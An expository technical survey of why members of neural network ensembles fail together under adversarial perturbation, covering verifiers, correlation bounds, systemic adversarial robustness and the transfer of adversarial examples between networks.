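# Shared failures in neural network ensembles under adversarial perturbation, and selecting members by verification

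## Ensembles, adversarial perturbations and network verifiers

An ensemble of neural networks uses a fixed rule to combine the outputs of separately trained networks into one decision. For example, five networks might each read a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit and choose a label from "0" to "9", with the most common label becoming the answer. An attacker may lighten or darken every pixel by an amount too small to make a person misread the digit. The question is whether a single altered image can make most of the five networks choose a wrong label.

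Ensembles work well when their members err independently. If each of five classifiers errs on 5% of images, and the errors are statistically independent, three or more err together on only about 0.12% of images. But if all five err on the same images in the same way, the ensemble also errs on 5%, no better than a single network. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of ten members that behave identically on some part of the input space, where the ensemble is no more robust than any one of them. An attacker can search for images in such a region, so independent errors on ordinary images offer little assurance of robustness.

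### Classifiers and the rules that combine them

A classifier takes an input x, here the list of an image's pixel values, and computes one number for each label. These numbers are its scores, and the label with the highest score is its output. Write s(x, j) for the score of label j, and let c be the correct label. The margin is then

s(x, c) − max s(x, j), with the maximum over all labels j other than c.

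A positive margin means the classification is correct, and a negative margin means it is wrong. A margin of zero is a tie, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) breaks in favour of the label listed first.

A stack of layers computes the scores. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), matters most for verification. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a toy network that Amir and colleagues use, the input (1, −5) becomes (−8, 1) after the first weighted sums, (0, 1) after the ReLU, and finally the two scores 6 and 3. The network picks the first label, and if that label is correct, the margin is 3.

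Research on this subject often uses three public image datasets. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so one image is a list of 784 numbers. Fashion-MNIST uses the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing, which are harder to tell apart. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles.

Ensembles commonly combine their members' outputs by majority vote or by averaging. Majority vote picks the label that the most members choose. With five members, the correct label wins despite any two errors, and it can win despite three if the three wrong members choose different labels. For example, two votes for "0" beat one each for "2", "6" and "8". Averaging takes the mean of the members' scores for each label and picks the label with the highest mean.

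Majority voting and averaging can disagree, because averaging takes account of how strongly each member favours a label. Suppose the image shows a "0". Three members score "0" at 0.5 and "6" at 0.4, while the other two score "0" at 0.05 and "6" at 0.9. The vote goes to "0", three to two. The mean scores are 0.32 for "0" and 0.60 for "6", so averaging gives the wrong answer although most members are right. Averaging can also give the right answer when three members are narrowly wrong and the other two are confidently right.

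An averaging rule must also specify whether it averages logits or probabilities. Logits are a classifier's raw scores, which the last layer often converts with the softmax function into positive numbers that sum to 1 and behave like probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) averages the probabilities, whereas *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) averages the logits. Softmax keeps the order of the scores within one network, so it never changes that network's label. But applying it before averaging can change the ensemble's label, because one member with an enormous logit can outweigh the rest, while a probability cannot exceed 1. A claim about an ensemble's robustness under one rule therefore doesn't automatically hold under another.

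The members of an ensemble differ mainly because training is random. Each run starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and the error function has many local minima, so two runs on the same data end in different networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this randomness to build ensembles by training several networks (five by default) independently on the whole training set, each with its own initial weights and data order. They preferred this to bagging, an older method that trains each member on a random resample of the data, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and deep networks generally do better with more. The standard meaning of "deep ensemble" has hardly changed since, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines it the same way.

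The recipe was meant to produce good uncertainty estimates. It optionally trains each member on adversarial inputs constructed against that member alone, but nothing in the procedure pushes the members to fail on different inputs.

### Perturbation balls and attacks

Defining "slightly altered" requires a measure of distance. Under the maximum-change norm, written ‖·‖∞, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an image x₀ is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, then ε = 0.05 lets each of the 784 pixels change independently by up to about 13 steps on a grey scale of 0 to 255. Geometrically, this ball is a cube with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, and errors may also lie in its interior, so checking it point by point is infeasible.

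The shape of the ball depends on the norm. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses Euclidean distance, and Bollig illustrates robustness with the Manhattan distance, the sum of all pixel changes. The choice matters a good deal in high dimensions. For an image with 784 pixels, a corner of the maximum-change ball of radius ε lies at Euclidean distance √784 ε = 28ε from the centre. A guarantee for the Euclidean ball of radius 0.05 therefore covers only a small part of the maximum-change ball with the same radius.

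A network is robust around x₀ if it gives every point in the ball the same label as x₀, even if that label is wrong. A network that labeled every image "7" would therefore be robust everywhere. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point of their perturbation ball, is a stricter and more useful measure. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, since each input belongs to its own ball. It also depends on the radius ε and the norm, so a figure for robust accuracy can't be interpreted without both.

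Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack on an ensemble, the attacker knows the combination rule and every member's architecture and weights, and uses them to search for an input that the ensemble misclassifies. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and makes an adversarial input against another network, perhaps one they trained themselves. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of such inputs to fool networks they were not designed for. A white-box attacker can do everything that a transfer attacker can, so transferred inputs are an easier test for an ensemble than white-box attacks. Robust accuracy counts even one misclassified point in the ball as a failure, whether or not an attacker would have found it.

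The usual search method is a gradient attack. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error, in one or more steps, while staying inside the ball. Because the attack follows the local slope from its starting point, it can end at a correctly classified input even when the ball contains an adversarial one.

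### Verification queries

A verifier is a program that either finds an input violating a stated property of a network or proves that none exists. Its task, the query, consists of the network, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and the verifier must determine whether some input satisfies both. For the robustness of a digit classifier around an image x₀ with correct label c, the conditions are:

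- P: every pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by at most ε.
- Q: s(x, j) ≥ s(x, c) for at least one label j other than c.

The query describes the error, so SAT (satisfiable) means that the verifier has found an image in the ball that the network misclassifies. UNSAT means that no such image exists, and since Q counts a tie as an error, UNSAT guarantees a positive margin throughout the ball. If the verifier reaches its limit without finding either result, the outcome is a timeout. A query can also cover two networks that receive the same input, with a condition on the outputs of both.

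When a verifier times out on some images, it can only give a range for robust accuracy. Suppose it runs on 200 test images, proves 120 safe, finds errors for 60 and times out on 20. The robust accuracy on these images is then between 60% and 70%. A gradient attack gives only an upper limit, because the images it fails to break may still be unsafe.

A SAT result is also easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT result, because anyone can run the network on the offending image, while an UNSAT result depends on the verifier being correct. The rules of the annual verification competition reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers generally do not know the true answer to a query in advance. When two verifiers contradict each other, the one reporting SAT must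 produce a valid counterexample. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct SAT or UNSAT result, gets none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong result.

Rounding complicates even this check. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers run the network with limited precision, so an image very close to a tie may fall on either side depending on the software. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the conditions by a small tolerance. This changed the problem, because loosening the conditions can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one. In 2026 the organisers required the input condition to hold exactly. An input whose outputs met Q only to within 0.0001 still earned points, but it no longer counted as a refutation of another verifier's UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise.

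### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A sound verifier never reports UNSAT when an error exists. A complete one can also settle every query, given enough time. Completeness is hard to achieve because of the ReLU nodes, each of which is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, returning zero. Once every node is fixed in one state, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming solves efficiently. But n nodes allow 2ⁿ combinations of states, more than a billion for n = 30.

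Incomplete verifiers avoid the combinations by approximating. They compute a range that contains every output reachable from the ball, along with some that are not. If the range contains no error, the verifier returns UNSAT. If it contains one, the error may be real or a product of the approximation, and the verifier cannot determine which.

Approximating each term separately can leave a property undecided, and splitting a ReLU node into its two states can then settle it. For example, let z = ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, and ask whether z can be negative. Treated separately, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and x between −1 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2, which doesn't rule out a negative z. Splitting the node gives two cases. When it is active, x is at least 0 and z = x − x = 0. When it is inactive, x is at most 0 and z = −x, so z is never negative in either case.

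Verifiers based on branch and bound compute a quick bound, stop if it suffices, and otherwise split a node and bound each half. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines this splitting with fast bounds computed on graphics processors. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists two other foundations for complete verifiers. One is mixed integer programming, where a 0-or-1 variable can record the state of each node. The other is SMT solving, which joins logical case analysis to arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT-based verifier of the same name, which lets intermediate values violate the ReLU rule for a while, repairs them step by step, and splits a node only when repairs do not suffice.

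For ReLU networks, deciding whether any input meets given linear conditions on input and output is NP-complete, and every known method for it takes exponential time in the worst case. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that found solutions quickly in every case would also solve a huge class of other problems for which no fast method is known. Katz and colleagues announced the result with a proof that relies on guessing an input and running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this proof did not limit how many digits the guessed numbers might need. They repaired it by guessing the state of each ReLU node instead and using linear programming for the rest.

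The hardness proof shows that a network can encode any formula of a standard hard problem. It builds the network from small pieces such as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which computes a logical "or" because it equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Sälzer and Lange showed that the hardness persists for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Proving that no error exists is the complement of this problem, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies it as coNP-complete. An image that causes an error is a short proof that the error exists, but no comparably short proof of absence is known in general. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the practical choice as one between exponential time in the worst case and a polynomial-time relaxation that gives up completeness.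 The worst case need not be typical, and Katz and colleagues report that a search can often ignore many of the nodes. Size is still a serious disadvantage for ensembles. Five members joined by an averaging layer form one network with five times as many ReLU nodes, and if each member has 30, the number of possible combinations of node states rises from about 10⁹ to about 10⁴⁵.

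## How to tell whether ensemble members fail together

### Errors on unaltered images

Suppose two networks misclassify shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of images. To find how closely their errors coincide, write 1 for each error and 0 for each correct label, so that each network has a list of ones and zeros, and let ρ be the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The share of images that both networks get wrong is then

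P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the excess due to correlation. If both networks err on 20% of images, the joint error rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Independent networks err together on 4% of images. With ρ = 0.5 the rate triples to 12%, so when one network is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time. With ρ = 1 both err on the same 20%. Since the joint error rate can't be negative, ρ can't fall below −0.25 here, and at that value the networks never err on the same image.

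When two networks have different error rates, the correlation between their errors can be low even if the worse network makes every error the better one makes. For example, if the better network errs on 1% of images and the worse one errs on those same images and others, for a total of 20%, they err together on 1% of images, but ρ is only about 0.2.

For a majority vote, the question is how often more than half of the members are wrong. If five independent members each err on 20% of images, three or more are wrong on

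10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

of them, or about 5.8%. Five identical members are all wrong on 20%. Real ensembles usually lie somewhere in between, and the correlations between pairs of members don't settle where. Take three members that each err on 20% of images, with every pair erring together on 4%, so that ρ = 0 for each pair. If no image fools all three, each pair has its own 4% of images on which exactly two members are wrong, and a majority is wrong on 12%. If the joint errors of all three pairs fall on the same images, a majority is wrong on only 4%. Full independence gives 10.4%.

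Any statistic that depends only on pairs of members, such as the share of images on which exactly one of two members is right, has the same value in all three of these cases. Researchers have proposed many pairwise measures of ensemble diversity, and others that cover all members at once. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten of these measures in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy*. They found the measures only loosely related to ensemble accuracy, and so doubted their usefulness for building real ensembles.

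Errors can also correlate without any shared flaw, because some images are harder than others. Suppose two networks never err on the easier half of the images and err independently on 40% of the harder half. Each network errs on 20% of all images and both err on 8%, so ρ = 0.25.

### Evidence from separately written programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before deep ensembles existed. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities, working without contact with each other, wrote software that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program ran on a million random inputs. Knight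 and Leveson reported that the programs were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts.

The assumption that members fail independently is harder to check when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

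Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They combined agents, language models and programming languages in 69 ways and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of a million random inputs, but this happened on 429. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

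Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. Different agents and models made this mistake in different programming languages.

Voting helped despite the correlation. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that had no failures. Two flawless programs outvote the third whatever the correlation, so the number of trios that never failed is weaker evidence of useful diversity than it looks. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419, because voting removed the errors that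 only one bad program made but kept those that several programs shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how often each pair of programs failed the same tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. For example, if one program fails four of ten tests and the other fails five, the expected number is two. Their score is the actual number of shared failures minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation that the number of shared failures would have if each program's failures fell on random tests. If these two programs share four failures, the score is about 2.4.

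Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs were above the independent level by a statistically significant margin. A majority vote of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same language model. As Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge, their baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess may reflect difficult tests rather than shared faults.

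These experiments concern programs, so they apply to image classifiers only by analogy. But networks that learn from the same images have something like a common specification, and training them separately does not guarantee independent errors, just as using separate programmers did not.

### Three senses of joint failure

Once an attacker may alter the image, two networks can fail together in several senses:

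- Shared clean error: both misclassify the same unaltered image.
- Separate weaknesses: each misclassifies some point in the image's perturbation ball, though not necessarily the same point.
- Mutual error: both misclassify one and the same point in the ball.

A shared clean error is always a mutual error, because the ball around an image includes the unaltered image. A mutual error implies that each network has a weakness in the ball, but neither implication holds in reverse.

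Whether ensemble members fail together depends on where their weaknesses lie, as a simplified case with one pixel and two labels shows. An attacker can change the pixel by any amount d between −1 and 1. Network A is wrong when d is above 0.6, network B when d is below −0.6, and network C when d is above 0.8. All three are right on the unaltered image, where d = 0. A and B are never wrong at the same point, but A and C are both wrong when d is above 0.8, so an attacker who sets d = 0.9 defeats a majority vote of the three. If C were instead wrong only between 0.2 and 0.4, no value of d would defeat the vote, although each network would be just as accurate on the unaltered image and just as easy to fool on its own.

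The same ambiguity affects results for a whole test set. If each of two networks has a weakness in 40% of the balls, they may have mutual errors in anywhere from none to 40% of the balls. Even if their weaknesses are in the same 40%, they may have no mutual errors, because the wrong points may lie in different parts of each ball. Mutual errors can't be inferred from the networks' accuracy or individual robust accuracy, which is why the selection method of Amir and colleagues scores pairs of networks by their mutual errors.

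### Why independence does not stop an attacker

The voting figure of 5.8% assumes that the image is drawn at random, independently of the members. A white-box attacker chooses the image after the members are trained, and can pick one on which most of them fail. In the experiment with coding agents, the worst trio failed on only 419 inputs, or 0.04% of the random tests. Someone who knew of the mistake about circles could construct such inputs deliberately, which would make the failure rate on random inputs irrelevant.

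If members' errors are independent within a perturbation ball, joint failures must still exist there. For example, if each of five members independently misclassifies 1% of the points in a ball, three or more are wrong at about one point in 100,000, and all five at one point in ten billion. If each of an image's 784 pixels can take ten values inside the ball, the ball holds 10⁷⁸⁴ images. An attacker needs only one that fools the ensemble, and about 10⁷⁷⁴ of them fool all five members.

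Two members have no mutual errors only if they err in parts of the ball that don't overlap. In this example, their correlation over the points of the ball would then be about −0.01. A random sample of moderate size could hardly distinguish that from a correlation of zero, at which the members would have some mutual errors.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two theorems about a majority vote of k models from a Rashomon set, where k is odd. A Rashomon set consists of all models of a given type that come within a small tolerance of the best one on the training objective. The theorems assume that some rule, possibly random, assigns a perturbation to every input, and that each member errs on at most a share p of the perturbed inputs, where p is below 0.5.

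Theorem C.6 adds the assumption that the members' errors on the perturbed inputs are independent. The probability that a majority is wrong is then at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ.

For p = 0.2 the number in brackets is 0.8, so the bound is 33% for five members and about 0.001% for 51. The proof, a standard one for sums of independent events, starts with the expected value of an exponential function of the number of wrong members. Because the members' errors are independent, this expected value is a product with one factor per member. The last step is to choose the exponential that gives the tightest bound.

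Theorem C.7 replaces independence with a limit ρ on the correlation between any two members' errors. The bound becomes

p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] + k(½ − p)²).

The upper bound on the majority vote's error rate comes from the variance of the number of wrong members, which grows with the correlation ρ between their errors. If each member errs on at most 20% of inputs (p = 0.2) and ρ = 0.5, the bound stays above 47% no matter how many members the ensemble has. Adding members can bring the bound below 20% only if ρ is below about 0.14.

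Both theorems hold for any rule that assigns perturbations, including an attacker's, but p and ρ must describe the members' errors under that same rule. Suppose 40% of balls contain a point that fools all five members, and no member errs anywhere in the other balls. An attacker who finds those points makes all five fail on the same 40% of images. The correlation is then 1, Theorem C.6 doesn't apply, and the bound in Theorem C.7 is 96%. Under random noise, the same five networks might have almost uncorrelated errors and a bound that looks reassuring.

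Hsu and colleagues suggest that the failures of sufficiently diverse models "might be treated as largely independent events". That is an assumption about models under attack, but their experiments measure diversity as the share of ordinary inputs on which two models give different answers. They did find that when they attacked the best decision tree in each of six Rashomon sets, trees that disagreed with it more on ordinary inputs tended to remain more accurate on the adversarial inputs. However, these were transfer attacks, not white-box attacks on a whole ensemble.

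Hsu and colleagues also used an exhaustive search to attack up to ten trees at once, and found that the attack grew weaker on each tree as the number of targets rose. But the search looked for inputs that fool every chosen tree, while an attack on a majority vote needs to fool only six out of ten. They note that the two tasks differ fundamentally.

Their results on photographs of animals were less favourable. They tested ten image classifiers that shared a frozen feature extractor, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The classifiers averaged 97.3% accuracy on unaltered images. A gradient attack on one of them reduced its accuracy to 44.0% and the average accuracy of the other nine to 61.7%. The other nine thus lost about 36 percentage points, two thirds of the target's loss of 53. Switching to another classifier after an attack, the defence that Hsu and colleagues mainly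 advocate, would recover some accuracy, but the untargeted classifiers still misclassified more than a third of the attacked images on average.

### Counting the inputs needed to fool a pool

A mutual error involves two networks and one point. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a pool of any size by asking how many different perturbed inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of the networks. They are concerned that widely used models may share weaknesses, and they cite 2025 work that found correlated errors among large models with common training data and methods.

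For a pool of M networks, an image and a target share q, their measure is

SAR_q = (1/M) × the smallest number of points in the ball that together fool at least qM networks.

In systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), a network counts as fooled if at least one of the chosen points fools it. If no set of points reaches the target, SAR is 1 by definition. Averaging over many images gives the pool's SAR, and varying q gives a curve.

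Suppose a pool has four networks, A, B, C and D. One point in the ball fools A, B and C, another fools C and D, and no point fools all four. One point is enough to fool three quarters of the pool, so SAR at q = 0.75 is 1/4. Fooling the whole pool takes two points, so SAR at q = 1 is 2/4. If every point fooled at most one network, fooling the whole pool would take four points, and SAR at q = 1 would be 1.

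A low value means that a few inputs suffice, so the networks share weaknesses. A value of 1 can mean either that each network needs its own attack or that some networks cannot be fooled at all, so interpreting it requires knowing how robust each network is on its own.

The measure concerns pools of separate models, but it can also show that an ensemble's majority vote is robust. With five members and q = 0.6, the lowest possible value, 1/5, means that a single point in the ball fools three members. Any higher value means that no point does, so at every point in the ball at least three members are right and the majority vote is robust. This inference requires the exact value, which is NP-hard to compute in general. Computing it is a form of set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are networks, and each point in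 the ball provides the set of networks that it fools.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the value with a greedy procedure:

1. Search for one point that fools as many of the remaining networks as possible. For images, this is a gradient attack that raises the average error of all the remaining networks.
2. Keep the point and remove the networks that it fools.
3. Repeat until the removed networks make up the target share.

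If the joint attack fools none of the remaining networks, the procedure attacks one of them alone and sets it aside if that attack also fails. The points it keeps do reach the target, so their number can't be smaller than the true minimum, and the estimate is an upper bound on SAR. A low estimate proves that the pool has shared weaknesses, but a high one may mean only that the attack missed them.

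A theorem limits how far the estimate can exceed the true value. Let k* be the true minimum, k̂ the number of points that the procedure keeps, and τ the number of networks in the target share. Let α be a number between 0 and 1 such that the joint attack always fools at least α times as many of the remaining networks as the best possible point would. Then

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + (ln τ)/α) k*.

If r more networks must be fooled to reach the target, the k* points of an optimal solution together fool at least r of the remaining networks, so at least one of these points fools at least r/k* of them. The attack then fools at least αr/k*. Each step therefore reduces the number still needed by at least the fraction α/k*, and after about (k*/α) ln τ steps that number falls below one. For a pool of 20 networks and a target of 85%, τ is 17 and ln τ is about 2.8. The estimate is then at most 3.8 times the true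 value with a perfect attack, and at most 6.7 times with α = 0.5.

No one can observe α, however. For a single network, an efficient attack with any guaranteed α above zero would find an adversarial input whenever one exists, and so solve the NP-hard verification problem. The theorem therefore limits only the error that the greedy order of steps adds, not the error from points the attack fails to find, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it a decomposition rather than a certificate.

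They applied the measure to three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers each. In these experiments, a network counted as fooled when it labeled the altered image differently from the unaltered one.

| Pool | Networks | What varies | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | One hidden layer of 256 units | Initial weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | One hidden layer of 256 units | Also the sample of training data, image distortions and other training settings | 98.3% |
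| High diversity | 16 convolutional networks of several designs and 4 networks with one hidden layer | Also the architecture | 99.2% |

When each input value could change by at most 0.05, the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher estimated SAR than the other two pools, and it kept its advantage when larger changes were allowed. The low-diversity pool most resembles a standard deep ensemble.

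Diversity may be only part of the explanation. The high-diversity pool was also the most accurate, and its convolutional networks may be harder to fool individually. Networks that resist every attack raise the value towards 1, so a pool of stronger networks can score higher even if its members share the same weaknesses.

A second experiment controls for this better because it follows one pool through further training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a teacher network to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and used it to label 240,000 other images of digits. They then trained the 20 networks of the high-diversity pool further on these labels, a process called distillation, and tested them on 1,000 MNIST images. The number of distinct inputs needed to fool 85% of the pool fell considerably. Testing each network alone would have missed this change, because attacks on individual networks succeeded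 about as often as before.

The estimate may have fallen partly because the joint attack works better on networks with a common teacher, in which case the true minimum number of inputs changed less than the estimate did. Even then, the same attack would need fewer inputs to fool the pool. In pools of language models, too, further training on a common teacher's outputs reduced the estimated number of distinct inputs needed to make a given share of the models fail.

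## Why one perturbation can fool several networks

An adversarial input that transfers between two ensemble members is a mutual error, so whatever causes transfer also causes mutual errors. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) trace the first study of transfer to Szegedy and colleagues, who observed it on MNIST in 2013, even between networks trained on separate parts of the data. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers proposed three main explanations: the networks' errors grow in similar directions, their decision boundaries lie close together, or they rely on the same fragile features of the data.

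### Aligned gradients and near-linear behaviour

A network's loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Gradient attacks follow the loss gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. In a linear classifier with two labels, the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so this direction depends only on the weights and is the same for every image.

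Small changes add up in a linear classifier. Suppose each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.05 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 3.9. The same perturbation lowers the margin of a second classifier with similar weights by about as much. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014. Liu and colleagues report that the 2014 paper attributed transfer to perturbations that align closely with a model's weights, and tested the idea on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

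In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues showed that a harmful direction can be computed from the data alone. They trained several models to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. They then shifted each test image by a Euclidean distance of 4 towards the other digit, without consulting any model. The true digit stayed obvious, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

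| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would score about 50% on this task. Tramèr and colleagues also found that any linear or quadratic model whose weights did not align with the difference between the averages had low accuracy. Accurate linear and quadratic models must therefore share a weakness on this task. The convolutional network resisted the shift better, which suggests that this explanation applies less well to less linear models.

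Liu and colleagues compared five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. All five networks classified the original images correctly. For most images, the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. If the networks were linear, a perturbation along one network's gradient would barely affect the others. Yet when Liu and colleagues attacked one network, the others labeled only 5% to 39% of the altered images correctly.

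Transfer depended on the size of the perturbation. These attacks changed pixel values by about 23 (root mean square) on a scale of 0 to 255. Perturbations below 2 fooled the attacked network but transferred poorly. A network's gradient at the original image describes only the effect of very small steps, so it may be little use for predicting transfer at larger distances.

### What orthogonal gradients cost an attacker

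A linear example shows how much protection different gradients can offer. Suppose two members have the same margin m on an image, and a perturbation δ reduces member i's margin to m − gᵢ·δ. Here gᵢ is the unit vector in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and θ is the angle between g₁ and g₂. The attacker fools a member by reducing its margin to zero, since a tie counts as an error.

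Fooling one member takes a perturbation of Euclidean length m along its own gradient. To fool both, the attacker does best to move along the line that bisects the angle between the gradients. This line makes an angle of θ/2 with each gradient, so a step of length t lowers both margins by t cos(θ/2). Any other direction makes a larger angle with at least one gradient. The shortest perturbation that fools both members therefore has length

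m / cos(θ/2).

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) measures diversity by the share of perturbation directions that make every member less confident in the correct label. For two members, this share is (180° − θ)/360°, where θ is the angle between their loss gradients with respect to the input.

| Angle between gradients | Shortest perturbation that fools both | Share of directions that harm both |
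|---|---|---|
| 0° | m | 50% |
| 60° | 1.15m | 33% |
| 90° | 1.41m | 25% |
| 120° | 2m | 17% |
| 150° | 3.86m | 8% |
| 180° | none exists | 0% |

Adam and Speciel expect independently trained networks to have roughly orthogonal gradients, as Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet. To fool k networks whose gradients are mutually orthogonal, an attacker needs a component of length m along each gradient, so by Pythagoras the perturbation has length √k m. Fooling three of five members requires a length of 1.73m, and fooling all five requires 2.24m. Only one direction in 32 harms all five, but a white-box attacker can calculate such a direction.

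Orthogonal gradients thus increase the size of the perturbation an attacker needs by a limited factor. Doubling every member's margin would increase the perturbation needed to fool three of five members more than making identical gradients orthogonal would. Adam and Speciel similarly note that three copies of one well-defended network score worse on their diversity measure than three ordinary networks, but may be harder to fool.

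Gradients more than 90° apart help further, but in a large ensemble they can't all be much more than 90° apart. If all n gradients are equally far apart, the cosine of the angle between any two is at least −1/(n − 1). The largest possible angle is therefore 120° for three members, about 104° for five, and about 91° for 51.

However the gradients of an odd number of linear members are arranged, a long enough perturbation can fool a majority of them. A step in any direction that is orthogonal to none of the gradients raises or lowers every member's margin, and a step in the opposite direction reverses each change. Because the number of members is odd, one of these two directions lowers the margins of more than half of them, and a long enough step in that direction fools all the members whose margins it lowers.

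With two labels, the margin of an ensemble that averages its members is the mean of their margins. Five orthogonal gradients have a mean of length 1/√5, so fooling the average takes a perturbation of size 2.24m, compared with 1.73m for a majority vote. If the five gradients cancel out exactly, no perturbation changes the mean margin, but an attacker can still fool a majority.

These factors also depend on the norm. Suppose every pixel has equal weight in both gradients, and the gradients agree in sign on exactly half the pixels, which makes them orthogonal. Under the maximum-change norm, only the pixels where they agree help the attacker against both members. Fooling both then takes twice the change per pixel that fools one, instead of 1.41 times the change under the Euclidean norm.

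### Adversarial subspaces and nearby boundaries

An attacker has many directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many by searching for sets of mutually orthogonal perturbations that each fool a network. For a linear model, the size of the largest such set follows from the geometry above. A perturbation of length L fools the model if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least m/L, where m is the length of the shortest successful perturbation. For orthogonal perturbations, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most (L/m)² of them can succeed. If the attacker may move five times as far as the shortest successful perturbation, up to 25 orthogonal perturbations can succeed.

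On two fully connected MNIST networks, the method used perturbations of Euclidean length 5, equivalent to changing each pixel by about 0.18. It found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per image that fooled the attacked network, of which 24.87 also fooled the other. Random combinations of these directions, also of length 5, fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time.

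Tramèr and colleagues found that two convolutional networks shared much less. An average of 15.18 directions fooled the attacked network, but only 2.24 transferred to the other. Random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore describes one pair of simple networks on one dataset.

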